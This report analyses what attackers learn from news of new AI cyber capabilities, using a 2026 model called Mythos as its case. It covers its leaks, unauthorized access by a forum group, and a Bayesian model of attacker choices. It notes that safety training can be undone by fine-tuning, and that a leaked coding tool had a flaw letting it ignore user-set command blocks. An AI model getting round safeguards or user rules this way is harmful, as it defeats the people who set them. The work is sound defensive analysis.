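# What Attackers Learn from New AI Capabilities, and How Soon They Use Them

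## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) models are useful for both protection and attack. The ability to find flaws in software, for example, can help a company repair its products or help a thief break into them. Policy writers call such an ability a dual-use capability. A new one often appears first in a model that few people can use, even though news of it becomes public. This happened in 2026 with Mythos, a model from the developer Anthropic. Anthropic warned that adversaries would seek equivalent abilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal study of civilians who take part in cyber conflict, predicts that such abilities will spread beyond the restricted models that first had them.

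An attacker who cannot use a new AI model still learns from its existence at least that what it does is possible, which is called existence information. Sometimes the news also includes location information, a hint about where to look, such as the name of a product or a type of flaw. Defenders need to know how much this knowledge helps attackers and how soon they use it. A hospital wastes money if it rebuilds its network to counter an ability that criminals don't use for years, but it may be the first victim if it waits for an attack. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of the strongest models changes the calculation of risk for all organizations.

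### From flaw to patch

Suppose a small company sells a booking program to 5,000 dental clinics. Patients use it through a web page that lets them attach a photograph of their insurance card. The programmer forgot to make the page check that the file is a photograph, so a stranger can attach a short program instead, and the clinic's computer will run it.

The missing check is a flaw of the kind security specialists call a vulnerability. It does no harm while only honest patients use the page. To do harm, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of turning the flaw into an attack. Here the exploit is a suitably disguised file, plus the requests that make the clinic's computer open it and send back the patient records. An attacker may notice the flaw in an afternoon but take much longer to build a reliable exploit.

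The flaw is a zero-day as long as the company doesn't know about the missing check, because the company has had zero days to fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the term this way, but usage varies. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) applies it to any flaw that has no security fix available. The glossary entry *zero day attack*, from the US standards institute NIST, requires only that the flaw was "previously unknown", without specifying to whom. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates reports of software flaws, lists three common meanings of "zero-day exploit". If a researcher tells the booking company about the flaw on Monday and the fix comes out on Friday, an attack on Wednesday uses a zero-day by the NCSC's definition but not by that of Bengio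 and colleagues. This report uses the narrower sense, a flaw that the makers don't know about, because an attacker can learn of such a flaw only by searching for it or by dealing with someone who did.

That search is difficult and expensive, and a defender who notices an attack that uses the result may work out the flaw and fix it. People in the field call this "burning" the zero-day. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that owners of zero-days use them sparingly for this reason.

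Once the company learns of the missing check, it adds the check and releases a new version of the program. This repair is called a patch, and the flaw is now an N-day, meaning the public has known about it for some number of days. A patch protects only the machines that have it installed. If 3,000 clinics install the new version, the other 2,000 are still running the old one, and its flaw is now public. Attackers who use N-days look for machines that haven't been patched.

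Clinics delay patching because the computer would need a restart during opening hours, or because the technician comes only once a month. They resemble the firms discussed in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), whose security lags behind that of their peers. Large operators face harder constraints. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, points to systems that must run without a break, old equipment, and the short windows in which engineers can test a change. A patch that stops a power station causes the kind of outage it was meant to prevent. Because of these delays, N-days deserve as much attention as zero-days, even though they sound less alarming. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks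 on UK Infrastructure*, an account by RUSI, a London defense institute, of a speech by the NCSC's head.

### Models, safeguards and scaffolds

An AI model is a program that learns its behavior from data. What it learns is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Newer models can overtake it within months, but it keeps all its original abilities.

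Developers keep the weights of many frontier models on their own computers, and customers send requests to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer cannot recall the copies or see the requests people send to them.

This difference determines the value of a safeguard, which is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates measures inside the model from measures around it. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. Around the model, a second program can read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, and access controls determine who may use the model and for what. If a stranger asks for a file that will take over the clinic's booking page, any of these may stop them. If the same stranger downloads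 an open-weight model, they get only the trained refusals, without the second program or the access controls. The refusals are the weakest of these safeguards. The Forum warns that safety training changes how a model responds but leaves the underlying ability in place, so further training on harmful examples can undo that training.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a calculator that helps a model with arithmetic. For security work, a scaffold might install the booking program on a test machine and pass its code to the model piece by piece. It would then let the model send trial files to the program, show it the results and have it try again. Without a scaffold, the model can only comment on code that a person pastes in.

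People disagree about how much the need for a scaffold holds attackers back. One view is that restrictions on frontier models still work against the typical attacker, because a good scaffold takes months of design and specialist knowledge. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) accepts that premise but replies that states and organized criminals already have the time and knowledge, and that a scaffold becomes a commodity once somebody publishes it. This reply is convincing for a well-staffed gang, but it applies to a lone beginner only if somebody does publish a scaffold.

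The skill that fixes flaws can also help an attacker, because fixing a flaw starts with finding it. To repair the photograph box, the company's engineer might first ask a model whether any part of the program will run a file that a stranger has sent. The correct answer is the same for anyone who asks. A safeguard can try to guess the purpose behind the question, but a security researcher and an attacker may word it identically. Switzerland's NCSC notes in *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) that current models help researchers find flaws quickly, but that people can also misuse them to develop malicious software.

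Once they have the answer, the engineer has to write the check, test it and persuade 5,000 clinics to install it, while the attacker needs only one clinic that hasn't. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) treats this asymmetry as basic to the field and adds that AI speeds up the two sides' work unevenly. Searching for flaws is easier to speed up than installing patches, which takes coordination between teams and care not to break anything. Defenders do have an advantage when the company alone holds the source code, the human-readable text of the program, because it can search the code for flaws before the first clinic buys a copy. They lose that advantage with open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and New Zealand's NCSC, in *Frontier AI* (2026), expects extensive AI searches of such code. The National Academies' experts think that attackers will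 probably gain in the near term, and that defenders could come out ahead in the long run if investment continues.

### Who attacks, and with what

Attackers differ in skill, money and patience. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale that puts rough upper limits on what each kind of attacker can spend on one operation. The scale comes from an earlier report by RAND, an American research organization. RAND devised it for thefts from AI developers, but it also applies to other targets because it describes the attacker's resources.

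| Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled individual | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| Organized criminals | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| State, standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| State, top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

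Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place the capable lone professional, with several weeks and $10,000, between the first two rows. The figures in each row are upper limits, so the lowest class also includes hobbyists with less skill than the first row describes. The scale puts employees who turn on their employer in the same class as organized criminals. These employees have much less money and expertise than a gang, but they start with inside access. Thapa and colleagues also list hacktivists, who attack for a political cause.

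Each of these attackers would approach the flaw in the booking program differently. A state could keep the exploit for years in case someone it is interested in, such as a foreign minister, becomes a patient at one of the clinics. A gang wants money from as many clinics as possible before they install the patch. A panelist whom the Golden Gate Institute quotes said that when a cheap exploit appears, attacks with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) usually rise sharply, and the attackers run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks. The low-skilled individual could neither find the missing check nor write the exploit, and waits for someone to sell an easy-to-use tool.

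Such sales connect the groups. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) predicts "capability packaging", in which services adapt public exploits, scout for targets and guide buyers once they are inside. It rejects the idea that every small criminal will become an advanced hacker. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC likewise expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and rent out the result, which would help novices, who start from a low base. The least skilled attackers can therefore benefit from a new ability without learning to use a model themselves. AI developers' danger thresholds mostly concern help to people with little skill and, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, seldom cover the highly skilled groups that may be able to do the most harm.

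A threat model is a defender's account of who might attack, with what ability, and against what. A clinic's threat model might be that criminals who can use published exploits, but cannot find flaws of their own, will try to reach patient records on a computer that faces the internet. This justifies the cheap defense of installing every patch within a week. Suppose the clinic then learns of an AI model that finds missing checks like the one in the photograph box. The attackers and their targets probably stay the same, since according to the NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. But the clinic has to revise its account of the attackers' ability. Prompt patching is not enough against criminals who can find zero-days, so the clinic also needs offline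 copies of its records and a way to detect intruders. New Zealand's NCSC already advises organizations to assume that attackers will get in. The clinic cannot tell from the news when its criminals will acquire the new ability.

### Two delays

That date depends on two delays that people often run together. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its appearance in one that anyone can use without restrictions. The adoption lag is the time between the capability becoming available to attackers and its use in real attacks. With invented dates, the sequence looks like this:

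```
Month 0                     Month 9              Month 15
|---------------------------|--------------------|
restricted model            unrestricted         first real
finds such flaws            model does too       attack

|<----- diffusion lag ----->|<-- adoption lag -->|
```

The diffusion lag is nine months and the adoption lag is six, so the attack comes fifteen months after the capability first existed. Defenders rarely have all fifteen months to prepare. If the developer doesn't disclose the capability until month 2, the defenders' preparation window (the time they have to act before attackers do) is thirteen months. A clinic that needs a year to replace its old computers has just enough time if it starts at once.

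The diffusion lag depends on how closely the first developer guards its model and how soon others build and release an equally capable one. The National Academies' experts think that controls on access may slow the spread but are unlikely to last. The adoption lag depends on the attackers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) says they might hold back because attacks often require stealth and discipline, and AI tools are costly and can fail unpredictably. The paper still predicts quick adoption once costs fall, because phishing kits (ready-made sets of fraudulent messages and web pages) were also unreliable at first but made money when criminals used them in bulk. This precedent applies better to a gang that targets 2,000 clinics and can tolerate failing at most of them than to a state, for which one clumsy step may expose an operation that took years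 to prepare.

Someone who confuses the delays will misread a period without attacks. In month 6, the absence of attacks shows only that attackers do not yet have the model. By month 12 they have had it for three months, so the absence might mean that they find it useless or are still learning to use it. Attacks may also be happening without being reported. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a newsletter essay, lists the thin evidence on what AI can do for attackers and how many of them use it: a few test environments on which the models already score near the maximum, occasional incident reports from security firms, and AI companies' own counts of the flaws their models found. The first reported attack may come well after the first actual one, which would make the adoption lag look longer than it was.

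The simple sum also assumes that the attacker starts preparing only once the unrestricted model is available. An attacker who steals the restricted model in month 3 skips the rest of the diffusion lag. A gang that believes the announcement can build its scaffold and list its target clinics in advance, cutting adoption from six months to days. An attacker who takes from the news only the hint that booking programs mishandle photographs can search the code by hand and attack before month 9 without using a model.

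## How knowledge of a capability gets out

The gang that targets dental clinics would get very different amounts of help from an announcement, a hint about photographs and a stolen model. The table sorts what can get out into five levels, from least to most useful.

| Level | What the attacker has | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | News that an AI model can break into clinics through their booking pages | The product, the flaw, an exploit and the model |
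| Location | The product's name, or a hint that it mishandles photographs | The exact flaw and an exploit |
| Method | A working exploit, or a procedure for finding such flaws with a model | For the exploit, clinics that haven't patched; for the procedure, a model able to carry it out |
| Access | The ability to send requests to the model | Control of the model, since the developer can watch its use and cut it off |
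| Weights | A copy of the model | Computing power, a scaffold and people to run the attack |

An exploit for the photograph box works immediately, even for someone who doesn't understand it, but becomes less useful as clinics install the patch. A procedure for finding flaws stays useful against other programs for years, provided the attacker has a good enough model.

Access ends when the developer closes the account, but the attacker keeps any exploits the model has already written. They can also train their own model on its answers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Alibaba sent 151 million training queries to Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Someone who has a model's weights can use it as freely as an open-weight model.

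The order of the levels applies to attackers who can use what they get. A gang without programmers or large computers would rather have a finished exploit that works on the unpatched systems of 2,000 clinics than the weights of a frontier model.

### March 26: a draft about Mythos

Anthropic used an early version of Mythos internally from February 24, 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), a document of test results and safety findings. The public heard of the model on March 26, when Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported in Fortune that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to the public. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Anthropic's system for publishing its website made files public unless someone chose otherwise. Many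 of the files were unused images and logos, but one was a draft blog post about Mythos, with headings and a publication date, apparently meant for the launch.

In the draft, Anthropic claimed that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and that it scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time. Anthropic also predicted that more models would follow whose ability to exploit flaws would far outpace the efforts of defenders. Fortune's account of the draft doesn't give the scores or identify any vulnerable product, flaw or technique, so the leak counts as revealing only that the capability exists.

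Even at that level, some of it was already known. In February OpenAI had classed its GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic had acknowledged that Opus 4.6 could find unknown flaws in real software. But Anthropic had written in March that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recall in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Anyone who compared that statement with the draft could guess that the new model had narrowed the gap. Readers also learned that the model was expensive to run and would go first to organizations that wanted to strengthen their own code, so they could expect defenders to have it before the public did.

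A leaked draft can be wrong or out of date, but Anthropic removed much of that doubt by telling Fortune that it was testing a new model, which it considered "a step change". It also stressed that the files did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Neither the model's weights nor access to it had leaked, but the company had confirmed that the model existed.

### March 31: the source code of Claude Code

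Five days later Anthropic leaked part of a method. While releasing a version of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software on programmers' computers, it mistakenly published the source code. The leak contained around 500,000 lines in 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). The website Anti-Abuse says the code was exposed for about three hours, which is long enough to copy everything. The files contained the model's scaffold, including its instructions and some of its guardrails, but not the weights or, according to Anthropic, any sensitive customer data or credentials.

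Nolan judged this leak potentially more damaging than the draft. It probably was for rival companies, since the code showed how a successful product works, but it was less useful for breaking into computers than its size suggests. Customers could already run the finished tool, so the source mainly helped people who wanted to rebuild it around another model or study its connections to Anthropic's systems. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought such details might help sophisticated attackers look for ways around the safeguards. An early version of the tool had leaked in a similar way in February 2025, so some of its design may have been familiar.

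A week after Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code's source code public, Carlini and colleagues revealed that they had used Claude Code as the scaffold when searching for flaws with Mythos. They ran it on an isolated machine with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability, a setup they called simple and had used in earlier searches. In Anthropic's internal tests, Opus 4.6 had almost never developed an exploit on its own, while Mythos Preview often did, so most of the difference probably came from the model, which had not leaked. A beginner who copied the code got a good scaffold but still had no model that could do with it what Mythos did.

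Anti-Abuse reports that the leak also helped reveal a flaw in Claude Code that could make the tool ignore rules users had set to block certain commands. Attackers who wanted to target programmers using the tool then knew where to look.

### April 7: the announcement

On April 7 Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead it gave eleven partners and more than 40 other organizations access for defensive work, under a program described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The technical post by Carlini and colleagues and the system card appeared the same day.

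These publications made the existence claim far more precise. Anthropic reported thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also reported that engineers without security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. The publications were also useful to rival developers, because Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these skills, which had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, any company that builds a sufficiently good general model should expect it to have the same skills, even if the company doesn't want them.

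Anthropic gave the location and other details of a few flaws that the software's makers had already patched. These included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found had no patch yet, and Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of those. For some, they published a digital fingerprint that would let them prove later what they had found.

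One of their descriptions still narrowed the search. It concerned an unpatched flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different cloud customers' programs apart. The post did not name the product, but it mentioned that the product was written in a programming language designed to prevent a common class of errors, and that the flaw was in code that bypasses this protection. Few products fit that description, so it hinted at where the flaw was.

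The technical post also outlined the method. The model ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, many copies of it examined different files at once, and a final copy discarded trivial reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the old flaw. On RAND's scale of attackers, $20,000 is twice the budget of a capable lone professional and a small expense for a gang. After April 7, a gang could plan such a search and estimate its cost, but it lacked a model of that quality.

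### The users who got in

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on April 21, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information from an earlier leak at another company to guess where to find the model.

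According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. That is fairly good evidence that the group got in. The source also said that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that the users built simple websites with it. The evidence that they did no harm comes largely from their own side.

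The group did not need the details that Anthropic was withholding, because it could have asked the model to find the flaws again. It may also have faced fewer restrictions than customers of public models. Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview for misuse but did not automatically block suspicious requests, because it expected only vetted partners to use the model. If the same settings applied in the contractor's environment, the intruders' requests would not have been automatically blocked either.

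The group did not have the weights, so Anthropic could shut it out once it knew about the access. Two weeks passed before Bloomberg's report. Anthropic then said that it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its systems. Inblix's *US government suspects China linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026), a short summary of later press coverage, states that the group kept its access for two weeks. According to Tech Brew, CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, had no access during that time.

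David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He reasoned that thousands of people at the approved companies could probably reach the model. This makes access by a foreign state plausible, but it is not direct evidence that it happened.

In June the US government restricted exports of Mythos. *China may have accessed Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it feared that a group linked to China had used the model. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* cites a competing account in other newspapers, in which officials worried about SK Telecom, a South Korean company with suspected ties to China. SK Telecom had received access to a later version, Mythos 5, through Anthropic's own program, so this account does not involve a break-in. Neither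 account establishes that a Chinese agency obtained access.

### Learning from public sources

Attackers can learn a lot without a leak, because developers routinely publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws in real software from a description, Anthropic reported 0.83 for Mythos Preview and 0.67 for Opus 4.6. A score alone doesn't enable an attack, but if the developer of an open-weight model later reports a score above 0.8 on the same test, a criminal has a good idea of which model to download. A benchmark stops being useful for this once models solve all of it, as Mythos Preview did with the tasks Anthropic ran from an older test called Cybench. In May, Anthropic's researchers presented a newer measure in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

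Outside evaluations are more credible than a developer's own scores, and they also reveal a model's limits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the model was "a step up" from its predecessors, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* stresses that, in the same tests, the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. In external tests reported in the system card, it completed an attack on a simulated company network but failed against a simulated industrial system. An attacker could conclude that small, poorly guarded networks make the best targets, though most criminals already know this.

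Attackers can learn from press briefings when a capability is likely to spread. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, estimated that other companies would release models similar to Mythos in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Graham spoke publicly because the security industry needed to know what might be coming. A gang that read the same interview would have learned that it might be able to get such a model between October 2026 and October 2027 without having to steal one.

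Governments also reveal what a model can do, sometimes in a passing remark. In June a US official remarked that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during a test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). A foreign intelligence service could learn from this that such flaws exist and that a model as capable as Mythos can find them, but not where they are, because "classified systems" is too broad a category.

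*China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article naming Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. At least one rival government was evidently following the disclosures. The article also brought them to Chinese readers who may have missed the American announcements.

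Financial markets can spread the news further. If the shares of security companies fall sharply after a leak, people who never read about software hear that an AI model has frightened investors. But a share price contains no technical detail, and investors can misjudge a rumor.

### The suspicion that the warnings are marketing

An attacker has some reason to doubt all this. Anthropic sells access to its models, and calling one too dangerous to release makes it sound very capable. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing." Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" around the announcement.

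*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, makes the most specific complaint. It objects that the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card doesn't count or list the zero-days, break them down by severity, or give a rate of false alarms. The claim of "thousands" appears only in the announcement and the technical post.

Carlini and colleagues concede that some of their claims are hard to verify because they are keeping unpatched flaws secret. Their figure for severe flaws is also partly an extrapolation, since it assumes that the rest of the model's reports are as good as the 198 checked by experts contracted by Anthropic. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those 198.

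The stronger reply comes from people outside Anthropic. The AI Security Institute ran its own tests, although it noted that AI's cyber abilities had been improving rapidly before Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported on April 21 that it had used the model to find and patch 271 flaws, and a company has little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own product. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but this figure comes from the company selling the model.

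Altman's charge is about Anthropic's motive for promoting the model as it did, which this evidence doesn't settle. OpenAI released a restricted cybersecurity model about a week after Mythos, so perhaps both companies saw a real danger, or both had realized that restricting access helps sales. A warning can help sales and still be accurate. In March, the public had only a draft written for a product launch and the company's word, so an attacker could reasonably dismiss the claims as advertising. By the end of April, a government's tests and Mozilla's patches had made the claims harder to dismiss.

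## How knowing that an attack is possible changes an attacker's choice

Most people who read about Mythos in April 2026 got neither an exploit nor access to the model. Just knowing that such a model exists can still change what an attacker does, because searching for a new way to attack costs money even when there is nothing to find, and people are reluctant to pay for a search they expect to fail.

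### When an attempt is worth its cost

Suppose the gang that targets dental clinics is considering building a system to break into them automatically, using an open-weight model and its own scaffold. All the figures in this example are invented. The system would cost $50,000 to build, and if it worked, the gang would collect $500,000. The gang doesn't know whether any model can do this. If none can, it loses the $50,000.

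Call the chance that it can be done p, the gain V and the cost C. An attempt brings in p × V on average, so it is worth making when

```
p × V > C     or, put differently,     p > C / V
```

A successful attack would bring in $500,000 and an attempt costs $50,000, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10%. The gang puts the chance at 5%. At that estimate, an attempt would bring in $25,000 on average, half of what it costs, so the gang does better to keep sending phishing messages.

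Few criminals do this calculation explicitly, and it simplifies their position. A gang that can't afford to lose $50,000 will want better odds than 10%. C should also include the risk of prison and the money the gang could have made from phishing in the same weeks. For now, the rule also assumes that the gang will succeed if the attack is possible. Even so, it shows how news can change an attacker's choice without providing any technical help. If news raises the gang's estimate of p from 5% to 15%, the attempt becomes worthwhile, even though the gang is no better at programming.

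### How a report raises the estimate

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the rise. It depends on how often such a report appears when the capability is real (call this t) and how often it appears when the capability isn't real (f):

```
new p = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)
```

Suppose a developer announces that its model can break into computers automatically. The gang thinks a developer with such a model would announce it 90% of the time, and one without it would make the same claim 20% of the time, because exaggeration helps sales. With p at 5%, the rule gives 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19), or about 19%, which is above the threshold, so the gang should now make the attempt.

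A month later an independent institute tests the model and confirms the claim. The gang believes that such a test confirms a real capability 90% of the time and a false one only 5% of the time. Starting from 19%, the same formula gives about 81%. It may be easier to see why by counting 2,000 imaginary cases like this one:

| Cases that remain | Capability is real | Capability isn't real | Share that are real |
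|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| After the developer's claim | 90 | 380 | 19% |
| After the independent test as well | 81 | 19 | 81% |

The developer's claim rules out most of the false cases, and the institute's test rules out nearly all the rest. This works only if the institute's mistakes are independent of the developer's, so an institute that only repeated the developer's figures would add very little.

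In this example the gang had already made its decision after the announcement. The test matters more to an attacker with worse prospects. For example, an attacker whose gain would be only twice the cost needs a p above 50%, and so ignores the announcement but acts on the test. A credible test can also persuade defenders whom the announcement did not. A hospital deciding whether to replace its network compares the cost with the chance of an attack, and its managers also trust an independent test more than a press release. If the hospital and the gang read the same published test, nobody can make it convincing to only one of them.

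A test can also discourage attackers. If the institute had failed to confirm the claim, 9 real cases and 361 false ones would remain, and p would fall to about 2.4%, lower than before the announcement. When Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, attackers interested in such networks had a reason to wait.

The result depends heavily on the developer's reputation. If the gang thought that a developer without the capability would claim it 80% of the time, the announcement would raise p only from 5% to 5.6%. If attackers believed Sam Altman's accusation of "fear-based marketing", Anthropic's warnings would therefore be less useful to them. Defenders who believed it would also be slower to prepare.

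### Ideas, data and attention

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the paper's categories describe what an attacker can learn.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ, the blueprint of a bomb, or an exploit for the clinics' photograph box. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible sometimes makes it more likely that somebody will succeed in copying it. Such a demonstration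 provides existence information, which raises p in the decision rule.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search through countless ways of doing harm to find the best one, and that anything that singles out a few promising ways shortens the search. The decision rule doesn't cover this because it applies to an attacker who is already considering a particular attack. A gang could think of hundreds of crimes but will estimate the costs and gains of perhaps five. A week of headlines about AI and hospital networks may put using AI to attack a hospital among the five, even if the gang could have read the same facts a year earlier.

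Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes a 1979 case in which the US Department of Energy sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing Howard Morland's conjectures about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The lawsuit failed, drew attention to the article, and seemed to confirm officially that some of Morland's guesses were right. A lawsuit of this kind is strong evidence that a guess is right, since a government seldom goes to court over a wrong one.

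Bostrom's paper catalogs possible harms, but he deliberately does not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of sharing information. Historical cases are needed to find out how often attackers act on the knowledge that an attack is possible.

### Al-Qaeda and the warnings about biological weapons

In one such case, the attacker, al-Qaeda, left a written explanation. After an American bombing raid on Kabul in November 2001, a looter sold the Wall Street Journal a computer that the group had used. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, a summary of the Journal's first story, quotes a memo on chemical and biological weapons, apparently by Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the group's leaders. Its author writes that al-Qaeda had overlooked these weapons until "the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly warning that they were simple to make.

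A longer version appears in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, which takes it from a 2004 article by the Journal's reporter, Alan Cullison. The longer version dates the message to April 15, 1999, and adds the phrase "with easily available materials" to the remark about simple production. The two versions otherwise agree on this point. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, so he had little reason to invent the explanation for outsiders.

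The memo illustrates an attention hazard more than existence information. Al-Zawahiri noted that the enemy had begun thinking about such weapons before the First World War, so their possibility was no secret. They impressed him because they looked like a good investment. He wrote that they were as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against, which implies a high V, and the warnings had persuaded him that C was low.

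The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that one source of the warnings may have been US Secretary of Defense William Cohen. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound package of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, goes further, arguing that "severely overheated discussion in the United States" specifically provoked al-Qaeda's efforts.

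That claim is too strong, given other evidence. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s included a committee for weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced the group's interest in such weapons to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) attributes the weapons work to a longstanding ambition, which Osama bin Laden called a religious duty. These accounts are compatible with the memo if al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction and the warnings helped it choose which kind to pursue. If Tenet is right, al-Qaeda also learned from an example, since the cult had shown that a private group could carry out a chemical attack.

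The choice turned out badly for al-Qaeda, whose work Leitenberg calls "incompetent in the extreme". The program began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, the Pakistani microbiologist Abdur Rauf Ahmed, could not obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Ahmed's successor had only a bachelor's degree and had to abandon the laboratory when the American-led invasion began in October 2001.

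The claim that anyone could easily make these weapons was therefore false, at least for al-Qaeda. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it excludes the part of the warnings that seems to have appealed to al-Zawahiri. An exaggerated warning can lead an attacker to attempt something that an accurate warning would have discouraged. It may also cause the attempt to fail, if the attacker believes the exaggeration and budgets $4,000 for a job that needs far more.

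Governments can send the same message through their spending. In an abstract reproduced in the Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs, argues that the defenses many countries built after 2001 are "more persuasive than dissuasive". But a single memo cannot show how often such a message prompts a group to act, because many other groups must have heard Cohen's warning, and those that did nothing left no memo.

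### The atomic bomb after 1945

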